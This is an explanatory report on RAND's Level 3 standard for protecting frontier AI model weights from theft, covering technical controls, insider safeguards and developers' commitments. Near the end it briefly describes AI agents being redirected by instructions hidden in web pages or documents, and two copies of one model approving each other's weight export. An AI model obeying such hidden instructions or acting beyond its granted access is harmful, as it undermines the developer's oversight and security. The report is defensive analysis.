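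If no one has stolen a model, that may be because few criminals have tried. A thief can sell stolen customer records the same day, but a terabyte-sized model is useful only to a buyer with the computers and expertise to run it. As more people acquire both, more criminals will have a reason to try.

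## What do the technical controls require?

The technical controls for Level 3 create a series of obstacles to stealing the weights. RAND's 2024 benchmark summarizes each measure in a few words, while the August 2026 framework adapts the more formal controls in NIST's catalogue. The table sets the 2024 measures beside the closest NIST controls. Its last column paraphrases NIST's text, which RAND may have tightened, merged or left out of its framework.

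| Safeguard | RAND's Level 3 benchmark, 2024 | Closest NIST controls, with the lowest baseline that includes each |
|---|---|---|
| Devices and logins | Very frequent software updates; a check on each device before it joins the network | IA-2(1) and IA-2(2), multifactor login: low. CM-7(5), only approved programs may run: moderate |
| Separated networks | Dedicated devices for weights; "Advanced" stage of zero trust | SC-7(21), isolate chosen components: high |
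| Few copies | Centralized and restricted storage | CM-12, document where information is: moderate |
| Encryption | Encryption in storage and in transit, carried over from Level 2 | SC-28(1) and SC-8(1), encryption in storage and in transit: moderate |
| Narrow interfaces | Access only through software that makes copying harder | CM-7, turn off unneeded functions: low |
| Egress limits | Hardware-enforced limits listed only from Level 4 | SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration: none |
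| Logging and detection | Manual monitoring, automatic anomaly detection, decoys | SI-4, monitor the system: low. SC-26, decoys: none |
| Software supply chain | Software inventory; suppliers about as secure as the developer | SR-3, supply chain controls: low. CM-14, signed components: none |
| Physical security | Guarded or locked data centers; sweeps for intruders and devices | PE-3, control entry: low. RA-6, sweep for surveillance devices: none |
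| Outside red teams | Elite external team with access to design and code | CA-8, penetration testing: high. CA-8(2), simulated attacks: none |

Five of the ten rows contain a control that even NIST's high baseline omits, such as using decoys or sweeping for hidden devices.

The 2024 benchmark already included the measures in NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent. SP 800-171 is for contractors that handle sensitive government information, and is a shorter document that NIST derived from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53. A developer that met the 2024 benchmark has therefore already done some of the work the 2026 framework requires.

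### Devices and logins

A remote thief often starts with an employee's login. If the employee types a password into a fake page, the thief can use it on the real one. A hardware security key, which the employee plugs in or taps, prevents this. The real site sends a random challenge, and the key signs it together with the address of the site the employee is visiting. A signature for the fake address doesn't work on the real site.

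Level 2 requires these keys for any sensitive interaction with the weights. Users also have to authenticate again after a short gap, such as 60 seconds. Both rules apply at Level 3 too, because each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

A hardware key doesn't help much if the thief controls the laptop, since malicious software can act inside a session the employee has already opened. Developers also have to fix known software flaws quickly. RAND's Level 1 allows two weeks for updates to company devices, or a month in difficult cases. Level 2 suggests, for example, seven days for personal devices and 21 for production systems, and Level 3 calls for "very frequent" updates. The intruders who breached the password manager LastPass got in through media software on an employee's personal computer, using a flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

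Allowlisting goes further by letting a device run only approved programs. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists it among more than 100 new controls the company introduced around the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's own AI Safety Level 3 covers organized criminals, as RAND's Level 3 does, but fewer kinds of insider. RAND's 2024 benchmark put strict allowlisting at Level 4, so Anthropic adopted a version of it earlier than that benchmark required.

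Anthropic claims only that allowlisting, together with its detection software, blocks less sophisticated malware. This limited claim is reasonable because researchers need programs such as Python that run whatever code they receive, and an attacker who can give instructions to an approved program may not need to install a new one.

### Separated networks

The intruder looks for a route from the first laptop to the systems that hold the weights. Segmentation blocks most routes by dividing the company's network into zones and allowing only approved connections between them. It would have hindered the thieves in the earlier hypothetical case, who started from a salesperson's account.

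Under a related approach, zero trust, the system verifies the user and device behind every request, even one from inside the company network. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency divides progress toward zero trust into four stages: Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal. RAND matched these to Levels 1 to 4, making this one of the few parts of the 2024 benchmark with an external standard for each level.

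RAND's Level 3 also requires keeping the weights on machines used for nothing else. These machines have no email program or web browser, so a thief can't reach them with a malicious attachment. They still need some connections, because a training system has to receive data and code, and a system that serves customers has to receive their questions. Having fewer connections lets the security team inspect each one more closely. RAND's main theme for Level 3 is reducing these openings, which security engineers call the attack surface. RAND requires complete disconnection from outside networks only at Level 5, and even there not for weights in production use.

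Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also add network segmentation at the third level of their scale for algorithmic insights. A developer protecting both weights and insights can therefore use some of the same network design for both, although insights also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads, where segmentation doesn't help.

### Few copies, all encrypted

A separate network protects only the copies inside it. RAND's Level 2 allows untracked copies on internal servers if the developer either prevents copies that break its rules or regularly searches for them. Level 3 instead requires centralized, restricted storage. The closest NIST control, CM-12, requires an organization to identify and document where specified information is and who has access to it. For a frontier model, this record has to include checkpoints, backups and versions that researchers have modified, as well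 as the model that customers use.

Copies of the weights also leave the developer's systems when a cloud company serves the model to its customers. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent protections, including role-based access, audit logs and penetration testing. Otherwise, a thief could bypass Anthropic's defenses by attacking the least secure partner.

Encryption protects the weights even if someone steals a disk or taps a cable. RAND's 2024 benchmark raises the minimum key length from 128 bits at Level 1 to 256 bits at Level 2, and requires the developer to keep every key in a dedicated key management system.

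Handling keys securely matters more than making them longer. A criminal group can't guess even a 128-bit key, but it might find one in a configuration file. A 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, so a thief who needs several months to copy the encrypted weights can copy the key in a moment. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping keys in tamper-resistant hardware that decrypts data on request but never releases the keys.

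### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption doesn't protect the weights while the model is running. The processor needs the actual numbers, so the system decrypts them into memory, where an intruder with full control of the machine can read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The hardware encrypts the memory and runs the program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area isolated from the operating system, everything else on the machine, and the cloud provider's administrators.

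The developer stores the model weights in encrypted form and gives the key to a separate service. When a server starts, its chip measures the loaded software and signs the result, a step called attestation. The key service then compares the measurement with an approved one. If they match, the service sends the key to the protected area, which decrypts the weights. If an intruder has changed the software, the measurements differ and the service does not send the key.

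This protects against a dishonest cloud administrator, a compromised operating system and other programs on the same machine. It does not fix flaws in the approved software, so a bug that lets a caller read memory can still expose the weights. The model's answers also have to leave the protected area, so distillation still works. Because a frontier model runs on many chips at once, the links between chips need protection too.

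Someone with physical access may be able to defeat the hardware too. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to watch the encrypted traffic between processor and memory, and recovered secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD server processors. A Level 3 attacker could easily afford the equipment but would find it much harder to get it into a guarded data center, so confidential computing depends on good physical security.

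RAND's 2024 benchmark places confidential computing at Level 4, and only "when available", so a developer could meet the Level 3 benchmark without it. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly saw it as a strategic next step, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it too immature for production use. NIST's catalogue has no control devoted to confidential computing. The closest, SC-39(1), requires hardware that helps keep running programs separate, and none of NIST's baselines includes it.

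A requirement for confidential computing at Level 3 would go beyond both RAND's own benchmark and NIST's text. The hardware has improved since 2024, so RAND may have added one, but the framework's totals of controls and attack vectors do not show whether it did. Developers might find the technology worthwhile at this level even if RAND does not require it, particularly when they run models on rented machines.

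*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes dedicated hardware modules to protect weights where a trusted execution environment may not be enough, such as in highly sensitive national security settings. RAND recommended a similar idea for Level 5 in 2024.

### Narrow interfaces to the weights

Some people and programs need to use the weights even in a well-protected system. RAND's Level 3 benchmark limits authorized users to a software interface that makes illegitimate copying harder. The interface's code should offer only simple forms of access, and any outside code it uses should be well established and kept to a minimum. This helps protect the weights from a disloyal researcher or an outsider who has taken over a researcher's account.

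The hard part is deciding what the interface may return. A researcher who studies how a model works might need to see the internal signals it produces while answering a question. But if the interface also accepts any program the researcher writes, the program can read the weights and return them disguised as experimental results. Without a limit on the size of the results, one experiment might be enough to copy the whole model. If each experiment can return only one megabyte and the researcher runs 100 a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

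Level 3 also restricts how many requests a customer can make through the public interface with the same credentials, since a competitor could use millions of answers to train an imitation of the model. A well-funded group can get around this limit by opening many accounts. RAND considered defenses specific to AI less reliable than most of its other measures and expected its advice on them to change quickly.

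RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. An interface that lets hundreds of researchers use a model without being able to copy it makes the dispute less important. The developer then has to build tools for the experiments researchers run, or researchers will keep asking for exceptions.

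### How much does an egress limit slow a thief?

An egress limit, or cap on outgoing data, can delay theft even after several other defenses have failed. The length of the delay depends on the size of the file and the rate the company allows.

Suppose a model has one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, so the file contains 8 trillion bits. Dividing the number of bits by the connection speed gives the shortest possible time to steal the file. The last column assumes that the thief first halves the file by storing each weight in four bits.

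| Outgoing data rate | Full file, 8 trillion bits | Compressed file, 4 trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days |

At 10 gigabits per second, the theft could be over before an engineer has read the alert. At 10 megabits per second, the company has more than a week to stop it, but that may still be too short. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 had gone unnoticed for a median of 11 days. A cap therefore has to come with quicker detection than that median, or be low enough to make the theft take months. By then the developer might have released a better model, making the stolen one less valuable.

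Compression makes weights easier to steal, as the table shows. Rounding weights to four bits usually reduces a model's quality somewhat, but a thief may accept that, and the Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was a compressed version. A company should therefore base its cap on the smallest file that would still be useful.

A thief can also use several channels at once. If a company caps each server at 10 megabits per second but 100 servers have access to the weights, together they can send a gigabit per second, and the theft takes about two hours instead of nine days. The cap therefore has to apply to the total leaving the protected area. Even then, a thief could take a different part of the file from each of several data centers, or carry the file out on a portable drive.

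Customer traffic is harder to limit, because the service has to send out its answers. A service that produces a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, would need 32 megabits per second for the answers alone, so a cap of 10 megabits per second would cut off most customers. A thief who could send an extra 32 megabits per second unnoticed would need about three days to take the full file. At 1 percent of that rate, hidden among the answers, the theft would take more than nine months. Hiding data is easier in images and video, which are much larger than text.

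One solution is to give answers their own route, which accepts only text in the expected format, and to set a much lower cap on everything else. But the company sometimes has to move complete weights, for instance to open a new data center. At 10 megabits per second, that would take nine days per site, so engineers will want a faster route for approved transfers. Thieves will also target that route, so it needs stricter protection than any other.

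These complications help explain what RAND called a "heated debate" over rate limits in 2024. Some experts thought the limits extremely useful and workable without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views can be right about different systems, because a cap suits a storage system that rarely sends anything out much better than a research cluster with constant large transfers.

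Anthropic began using preliminary egress controls in May 2025 and described them as more experimental than its other measures. Its report doesn't give the limit on outbound data, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic said an early benefit of setting limits was that it had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had compromised much of its infrastructure would find it very difficult to take the weights before being noticed. It also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

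Anthropic's software controls go beyond RAND's 2024 summary of Level 3, which has no egress limit, but fall short of Level 4, where hardware enforces the limit. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to turn off a software limit, but cannot turn off the limit of a device that is physically unable to send data faster than a set rate.

### Logging and detection

RAND's Level 2 requires a record of every sensitive interaction, in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones, so a thief can't erase them. Level 3 adds human review of these interactions, software that looks for unusual behavior, and frequent searches for signs of an intruder already inside. It also requires regularly comparing each system with a trusted reference copy, known as a gold image, to find unauthorized changes.

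Automatic detection produces false alarms. If programs and staff access the weights 10,000 times a day and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of these accesses, the security team gets 100 false alarms a day. A real theft may add only one alarm to these, and the team could easily miss it, as the retailer Target appears to have missed warnings in 2013.

Honeypots, the decoys in RAND's Level 3 benchmark, avoid much of this problem. A developer can create a file that looks like the weights of an unreleased model but contains random numbers. No employee has a reason to open it, so almost any attempt to do so should be investigated. A large decoy can also waste days of a thief's time if an egress cap limits how fast data can leave the network. An insider who knows about the decoys can avoid them, so few people should know where they are.

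Anthropic uses honeypots, central logs and automatic alerts. Its egress controls and its rule that a second person must approve access to weights also make monitoring easier by reducing the number of legitimate events the team has to examine.

### Software supply chain

An attacker can avoid having to break into a laptop or the network directly by tampering with software that the developer installs. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package under the name of a component used by PyTorch, one of the main tools for training AI models. For about five days, people who installed an early test version of PyTorch on Linux could receive the package, which collected data from their machines and sent it out.

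RAND's Level 3 benchmark includes a software inventory, which lets a team quickly find every affected machine after news of such an attack. Suppliers should also have security comparable to the developer's. Level 4 adds a more technical measure, which is to meet the third level of SLSA, a framework for proving how a program was built and from what source code.

Anthropic uses the SLSA framework to verify signatures on its software, but doesn't specify an SLSA level. It also scans outside code for known problems and requires programmers to sign their changes cryptographically. Some changes to sensitive code need additional reviews. Claude models help with routine reviews, especially of less sensitive files, so that reviews don't slow engineers down too much.

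Signatures show who published a piece of software, but not whether that person is honest. In 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. A contributor had spent more than two years gaining the project's trust, then added the backdoor and published the release as a legitimate maintainer, so a signature check would have accepted it. Freund noticed because logins on his machine took about half a second longer than usual. RAND recommends using less outside code near the weights, which would reduce the number of strangers a developer has to trust.

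### Physical security and red teams

RAND's Level 3 benchmark requires data centers to be guarded or locked at all times, with frequent sweeps for intruders and careful searches for unauthorized devices. These measures are needed because limits on internet traffic don't stop someone from copying the weights directly onto a drive. At one gigabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte file to a pocket-sized drive takes about 17 minutes. RAND prohibits devices near the machines that hold the weights only at Level 4, so at Level 3 a technician with legitimate access might still have a phone or a drive. The developer should therefore also disable unused ports on the servers.

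Red teams test whether all these defenses work together. Under RAND's 2024 benchmark, the Level 3 red team should be an elite outside group with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. It should test insider threats and pay particular attention to the weights and to authentication. Access to the code makes up for a lack of time, because a criminal group can study a company for months, while the testers may have only a few weeks.

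Testers can try to steal a dummy file the same size as the weights, so that a successful theft does no harm. If they get half of it out before anyone responds, the company learns how much lower its egress limit needs to be. RAND's benchmark adds dedicated attempts to exfiltrate weights, both automatic and manual, at Level 4, but a Level 3 developer with an egress limit has good reason to try them sooner. Anthropic reports that outside audits of its initial ASL-3 design produced important suggestions for improvement, and that it continues to hire penetration testers.

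### Costs in money and speed

Anthropic has published one of the few figures on the cost of protection at about this level. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent its policy anticipated. At a company of 1,000 people, that share would be 52 employees. If each cost an illustrative $400,000 a year, the total would be about $21 million. That is more than 20 times the budget of up to $1 million that RAND assumes for a single criminal operation at Level 3, but defenders have to cover every route of attack all year, and they also protect customer data and other secrets.

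The staff figure leaves out equipment, outside testers and the time other employees lose to slower tools and extra steps. If 500 researchers each lost 2 percent of their working time this way, the company would lose the equivalent of ten full-time researchers. Anthropic says its new rules for code changes did not significantly reduce engineering speed, but it gives no measurements and makes no such claim about its egress limits.

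The extra work Level 3 requires depends on what a developer already has in place. In its 2026 work on algorithmic insights, RAND suggests that most frontier developers might already use the lower-level measures, which largely follow ordinary good practice. Restricted interfaces and dedicated machines for weights are more likely to need new engineering. Level 4 reduces productivity and convenience much more, according to RAND's 2024 report.

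The 2024 benchmark gives developers on a tight budget only limited help in deciding which controls to put first, because RAND's experts agreed more about which measures to include than about which mattered most. It generally advises developers to make the measures at one level work well before paying for the next. But a company in a hurry may need to start the slowest projects early, because it can buy hardware keys in a week and may need much longer to rebuild how its researchers use a model.

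## How does the framework deal with insiders?

Most of the technical controls restrict access to the weights, but a developer has to give some employees access. An insider has already passed the login checks and may know which alarms exist and who monitors them. When an engineer copies a weight file to steal it, the logs can look the same as when a colleague copies one to set up a new server. Outsiders can also gain an insider by bribing or threatening an employee, or by getting an agent hired.

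### Which insiders Level 3 covers

Level 3 covers theft by an engineer who acts alone, even a senior one, or who takes a bribe from a crime syndicate. If a foreign intelligence service recruited the engineer or placed them in the company, the theft is a state operation and belongs to Level 4 or 5.

The security team usually can't tell during a theft whether an insider is acting alone or for a state. It doesn't always need to, because a rule that stops a lone engineer from exporting weights also stops a spy who has only that engineer's access. A state is harder to stop when it adds something the engineer lacks, such as an undiscovered flaw in the approval software or a second recruit on the team that reads the logs.

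Some developers use a narrower definition of the insiders they protect against. In May 2025, Anthropic's safety policy limited its own third level to "basic" insider risk, which covered only staff who had no access to systems that process weights and could not request temporary access. The senior researcher in RAND's own example of an insider could well have such access and so fall outside Anthropic's definition, which is why a developer's promise to resist insiders means little unless it specifies which insiders it covers.

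### The safeguards

NIST's catalogue has an entry for each of the main insider safeguards. The table paraphrases NIST's requirements, and RAND's versions may be stricter.

| Safeguard | What NIST requires | Lowest NIST baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | AC-6: allow only the access that assigned tasks require | Moderate |
| Two-party authorization | AC-3(2): two authorized people must approve chosen actions | None |
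| Separation of duties | AC-5: identify duties that one person should not combine, and set access to match | Moderate |
| Vetting | PS-3: screen people before giving them access, and again under conditions the organization sets | Low |
| Behavioral monitoring | PM-12: run an insider threat program. SI-4(19): watch people identified as higher risks more closely | None |
| Departing staff | PS-4: end access within a set time, recover property and hold an exit interview | Low |
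| Contractors and providers | PS-7: outside firms must follow the organization's personnel rules and report staff departures | Low |

In 2024, RAND made two of these safeguards priorities for developers: reducing the number of people with access to weights, and setting up insider threat programs. If each person with access had a 1-in-1,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others, giving fewer people access would lower the chance of a theft.

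| People with access | Chance of at least one thief | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

Cutting access from 500 people to 20 makes a single thief about 20 times less likely and a pair several hundred times less likely. The chance of a pair matters most where one person can't export weights alone. Real thieves are not fully independent, since one can recruit another, but two people who each decided to steal on their own would also have to find each other. RAND's general AI security guide recommends limiting access to weights by role and privilege, which is a practical way to reduce the number of people with access.

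Separation of duties prevents one person from both committing a theft and hiding it. In NIST's standard example, the person who manages access should not also manage the audit logs. At an AI developer, the storage administrators could control who can read the weights while a separate security team keeps the record of who has read them.

Background checks can miss impostors because they examine an identity without confirming who is using it. In 2024, KnowBe4, a security training company, hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He passed four video interviews and a background check, and the company caught him only when his new laptop began loading malware. Level 3 does not cover people planted by a state, as he was, but any developer can meet new staff in person and check their documents before giving them access to anything sensitive.

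Monitoring is meant to catch insider threats that vetting misses. NIST says an insider threat program should include people from several departments, since the security team sees unusual downloads while human resources hears about grievances. NIST also has an optional control for monitoring new staff more closely during a probationary period.

Security teams should pay attention to departing staff before their last day. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program found that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. Closing an account promptly does not recover files the employee has already copied, so the team should also review what that person accessed in the preceding months.

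Contractors can be cheaper to bribe than employees. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support contractors to copy customer data and had then demanded $20 million. Through monitoring, Coinbase had already caught some of the contractors opening records without a reason and dismissed them, but it could not get the data back. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a cloud provider's technician who has no login to the model but has physical access to the machines that hold it. The developer can't vet the technician directly, so it depends on contract terms and evidence that the provider follows them.

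### One engineer, then two

Suppose an engineer who helps run a model wants to sell a copy of its weights. She asks the storage system to export the file, claiming that a test cluster needs it. The system holds the request until another authorized person approves it. Her colleague checks with the cluster's owner, then rejects the request because the owner knows nothing about it.

She could try to get around the rule by changing the software that enforces it. NIST also has a control for this, CM-5(4), which requires two people to approve selected changes to a system. She could try to smuggle the weights out through the research interface, but with a tight limit on the size of its results, that would take years. To steal the weights alone, she needs a flaw in the software or a copy that was left unprotected.

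Now suppose she offers a share of the money to a colleague who can approve exports. She submits the same request, and he approves it within a minute. Two-party authorization fails because the system can confirm that two authorized people agreed, but not that either of them is honest. Encryption doesn't help either, because an approved export includes the means to read the file.

If two insiders work together to steal the model, the company depends on safeguards that neither of them controls. If a separate team keeps the logs, it may notice a full copy of the model going to an unfamiliar destination, and an egress limit gives that team time to act. The two insiders would have to corrupt or deceive a third person to get past that team's monitoring.

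The company can also make the accomplice less useful by rotating approval duties, which NIST suggests as a way to reduce the risk of collusion. If the system picks one of 20 approvers at random, and one is an accomplice, the first request has a 95 percent chance of reaching an honest person. After ten requests, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one has reached the accomplice, but honest colleagues will probably have seen most of them. The system must also record withdrawn requests, or the engineer could cancel each one until the system picks the accomplice.

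A thief may not need a willing accomplice, because an approver who receives 50 requests a day will start to approve them without reading them, especially when they come from a friend. The approval rule works best where exports are rare enough that each one prompts a conversation.

### Two thefts from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole AI secrets for about a year before anyone noticed. According to the US indictment, he began in May 2022 by copying material from Google's source files into the Notes application on his company laptop. He then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal cloud account. The trade secrets in the charges concerned Google's AI chips and the systems that link thousands of them to train and run models, but did not include model weights.

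Google first noticed Ding's activity in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google found the earlier uploads only after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at an office entrance, which made him appear to be at work in the United States. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

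Two-party authorization for weights would not have stopped Ding, because engineers have to read technical documents all day and a company can't require approval each time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead recommend dividing such knowledge into compartments so that few people can see all of it. Weights are easier to protect from being copied into a notes application, because a terabyte is too much data to paste. The badge is more worrying for Level 3 because it suggests that a coworker may readily do a small favor that defeats a control, perhaps without knowing the reason for the request.

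Ding is also hard to classify as either a lone employee or a state's agent. A theft counts as economic espionage only if the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government, and prosecutors said Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent program. But he also stood to profit from his own start-up, and prosecutors did not have to show that an intelligence service had directed him.

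In an earlier case, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, left in January 2016 to start a company that Uber soon bought. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, alleged that he had downloaded about 14,000 files, totaling 9.7 gigabytes, some six weeks before he resigned. A review of his last 30 days would have missed that download. Waymo became suspicious largely by luck, when a supplier mistakenly copied it on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board that resembled its own. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a single file and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. The dispute was about hardware designs and internal documents, not weights, and a one-terabyte model would be about a hundred times larger than the alleged download.

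### Objections to controls on staff

Insider programs mostly monitor innocent people, and each false alarm can put an honest employee under suspicion. Law can also limit monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of a man whose employer had read his messages. One of the court's concerns was whether the employer had warned him beforehand. A developer can reduce the intrusion by logging every access to a weight file and leaving employees' private lives alone. This approach would miss some warning signs, such as sudden debt, but an employee in debt who acts alone still can't export the weights if the other controls work.

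Close supervision may also make employees less loyal. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon argued that employees who feel supported by their organization are less likely to harm it, and that heavy-handed security can increase the risk. Two-party authorization is easier to defend than behavioral monitoring because it can apply to everyone, including the chief executive, without treating anyone as a suspect. It also protects staff, because criminals have less reason to threaten an engineer who can't hand over the weights alone.

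Concern about spies can turn into suspicion of foreign employees, on whom American AI research depends heavily. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at US institutions had undergraduate degrees from China, compared with 37 percent from the United States. A developer that excluded foreign nationals would lose much of its talent, and US law restricts many forms of hiring discrimination by citizenship or national origin. NIST's catalogue has an optional control for citizenship requirements, PS-3(4), but none of its baselines includes it. A developer at Level 3 has little reason to add it, because that level's threat model doesn't include agents of foreign states. In RAND's work on algorithmic insights, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work appear only at the top two levels. A foreign government could still threaten an employee's relatives,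 but a developer can limit what that employee could steal without excluding everyone from the same country.

Employees who want to report wrongdoing also have reason to worry about the insider program's logs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said the company had earlier reprimanded him over a memo to its board that criticized its security against foreign spies. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Protecting weights conflicts less with whistleblowing than protecting documents does, because a whistleblower needs evidence of a problem and almost never a copy of the model. US trade secret law protects people who confidentially give secrets to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, and California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections help less if managers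 can search the program's logs to find out who spoke to a regulator. A developer could require a separate legal team to approve any search made for a purpose other than investigating theft.

### AI agents with an employee's access

NIST defines an insider as a person with authorized access. If RAND kept that definition, its framework does not count an AI agent as an insider, even one that reads internal code and runs experiments as an employee would. NIST's least-privilege rule would still apply to the agent, as it does to any program acting for a user.

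*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab that uses hardware keys, segmented networks and multi-party access, and aims to resist unsophisticated insiders but not sophisticated ones. The lab occasionally gives its AI model access to fairly sensitive internal resources, and that access can expand over time. A model that can find software flaws as well as a specialist can is more than an unsophisticated insider, so the lab could be giving access to something its defenses are not meant to stop.

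Some safeguards for people are easy to apply to AI agents. As with other automated programs, a developer can give each agent its own account with limited access and close the account when the task ends. Testing a model before use is only roughly equivalent to vetting a person, and it may not reveal how the model behaves later. An outsider may be able to redirect an agent without bribery, by hiding instructions in a web page or document it reads.

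Two-party authorization needs the most care. If one agent requests an export of weights and a second copy of the same model approves it, the approval is hardly independent of the request, because both copies share the same weaknesses and the same hidden instruction could mislead both. Any weight export that an agent requests should therefore require approval from a person, who first confirms with another person that someone needs it.

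## Do AI developers meet this level, and who can check?

OpenAI and Anthropic are probably close to Level 3 without fully meeting it. The best public evidence for this is press coverage of confidential reviews. For other developers, outsiders have little evidence beyond the companies' promises.

### What developers promise

Every policy that METR compared commits the developer to securing its weights once its models reach more worrying capabilities. But the wording varies a great deal, and some of the commitments are vague enough that they would be hard to break.

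| Developer and date of policy | What it says about securing weights | Whose terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Will keep protections at least as strong as its own ASL-3; recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry at higher capabilities | Its own for the promise, RAND's for the recommendation |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Recommends SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, SL4 for models that could automate it | RAND's |
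| OpenAI, April 2025 | Will apply its own "High" security standard to models with "High" capability; has yet to specify a standard for "Critical" ones | Its own |
| Meta, February 2025 | Will restrict access to a small team and protect against hacking and exfiltration | Its own |
| xAI, August 2025 | Security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its model | Its own, close to SL3 |
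| DeepSeek | No published safety framework as of December 2025 | None |

xAI's wording is closest to RAND's definition of Level 3, but leaves unclear whether a "non-state actor" includes a disloyal employee. For its most dangerous class of model, Meta promises only what is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", so it could cite cost as a reason to do less. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, which leaves it nothing to guard after release, although a thief could still want an unreleased one.

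OpenAI says it would halt development of a model with Critical capability until it had specified suitable controls. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits OpenAI with the unusual step of applying this rule to models it uses only internally, but points out that a company may never evaluate some internal models. For example, a version with its safeguards removed for research could be more dangerous than the public one without triggering the rule.

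Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations include SL4, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. One recommendation is weaker than SL3. It suggests precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is close to RAND's description of SL2, for models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.

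Under its old, stricter policy, Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if its competitors match them.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before announcing that it had activated the standard for Claude Opus 4. Previously, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. According to Anthropic (2026), the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The change may have been an honest correction of a claim Anthropic couldn't support, but it also made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it.

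### Anthropic's targets and its training delay

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap with dates. By January 1, 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems. By July 1, 2027, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. These are public goals rather than firm commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress. It withholds some details to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can see whether it reports success but can't easily judge whether it chose the right improvements.

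The roadmap also shows that security projects compete for staff time. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its more experimental security research from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on the ordinary improvements. It had also become skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. RAND's 2024 benchmark requires full isolation only at Level 5, so Anthropic doesn't need it to reach Level 3.

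On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, that no incident had prompted it, and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic's policy did not require the delay, but an April 2026 revision had made clear that the company could pause whenever it thought it appropriate.

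The delay gives Anthropic more time to improve its defenses before the weights of a stronger model exist. It does not directly protect the models Anthropic already has, and it is short compared with the security schedule, since the July target would still be more than five months away if pretraining started in January. Some improvements could be ready before the new model is finished, but during training Anthropic has to protect increasingly valuable checkpoints with incomplete defenses.

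### The reviews reported in December 2026

Four days after Amodei's announcement, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below Level 3. The wording is "at or below" in the body of *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), but only "below" in the summary above it.

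Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which supports the lower assessment. She said that improving would require isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow AI development.

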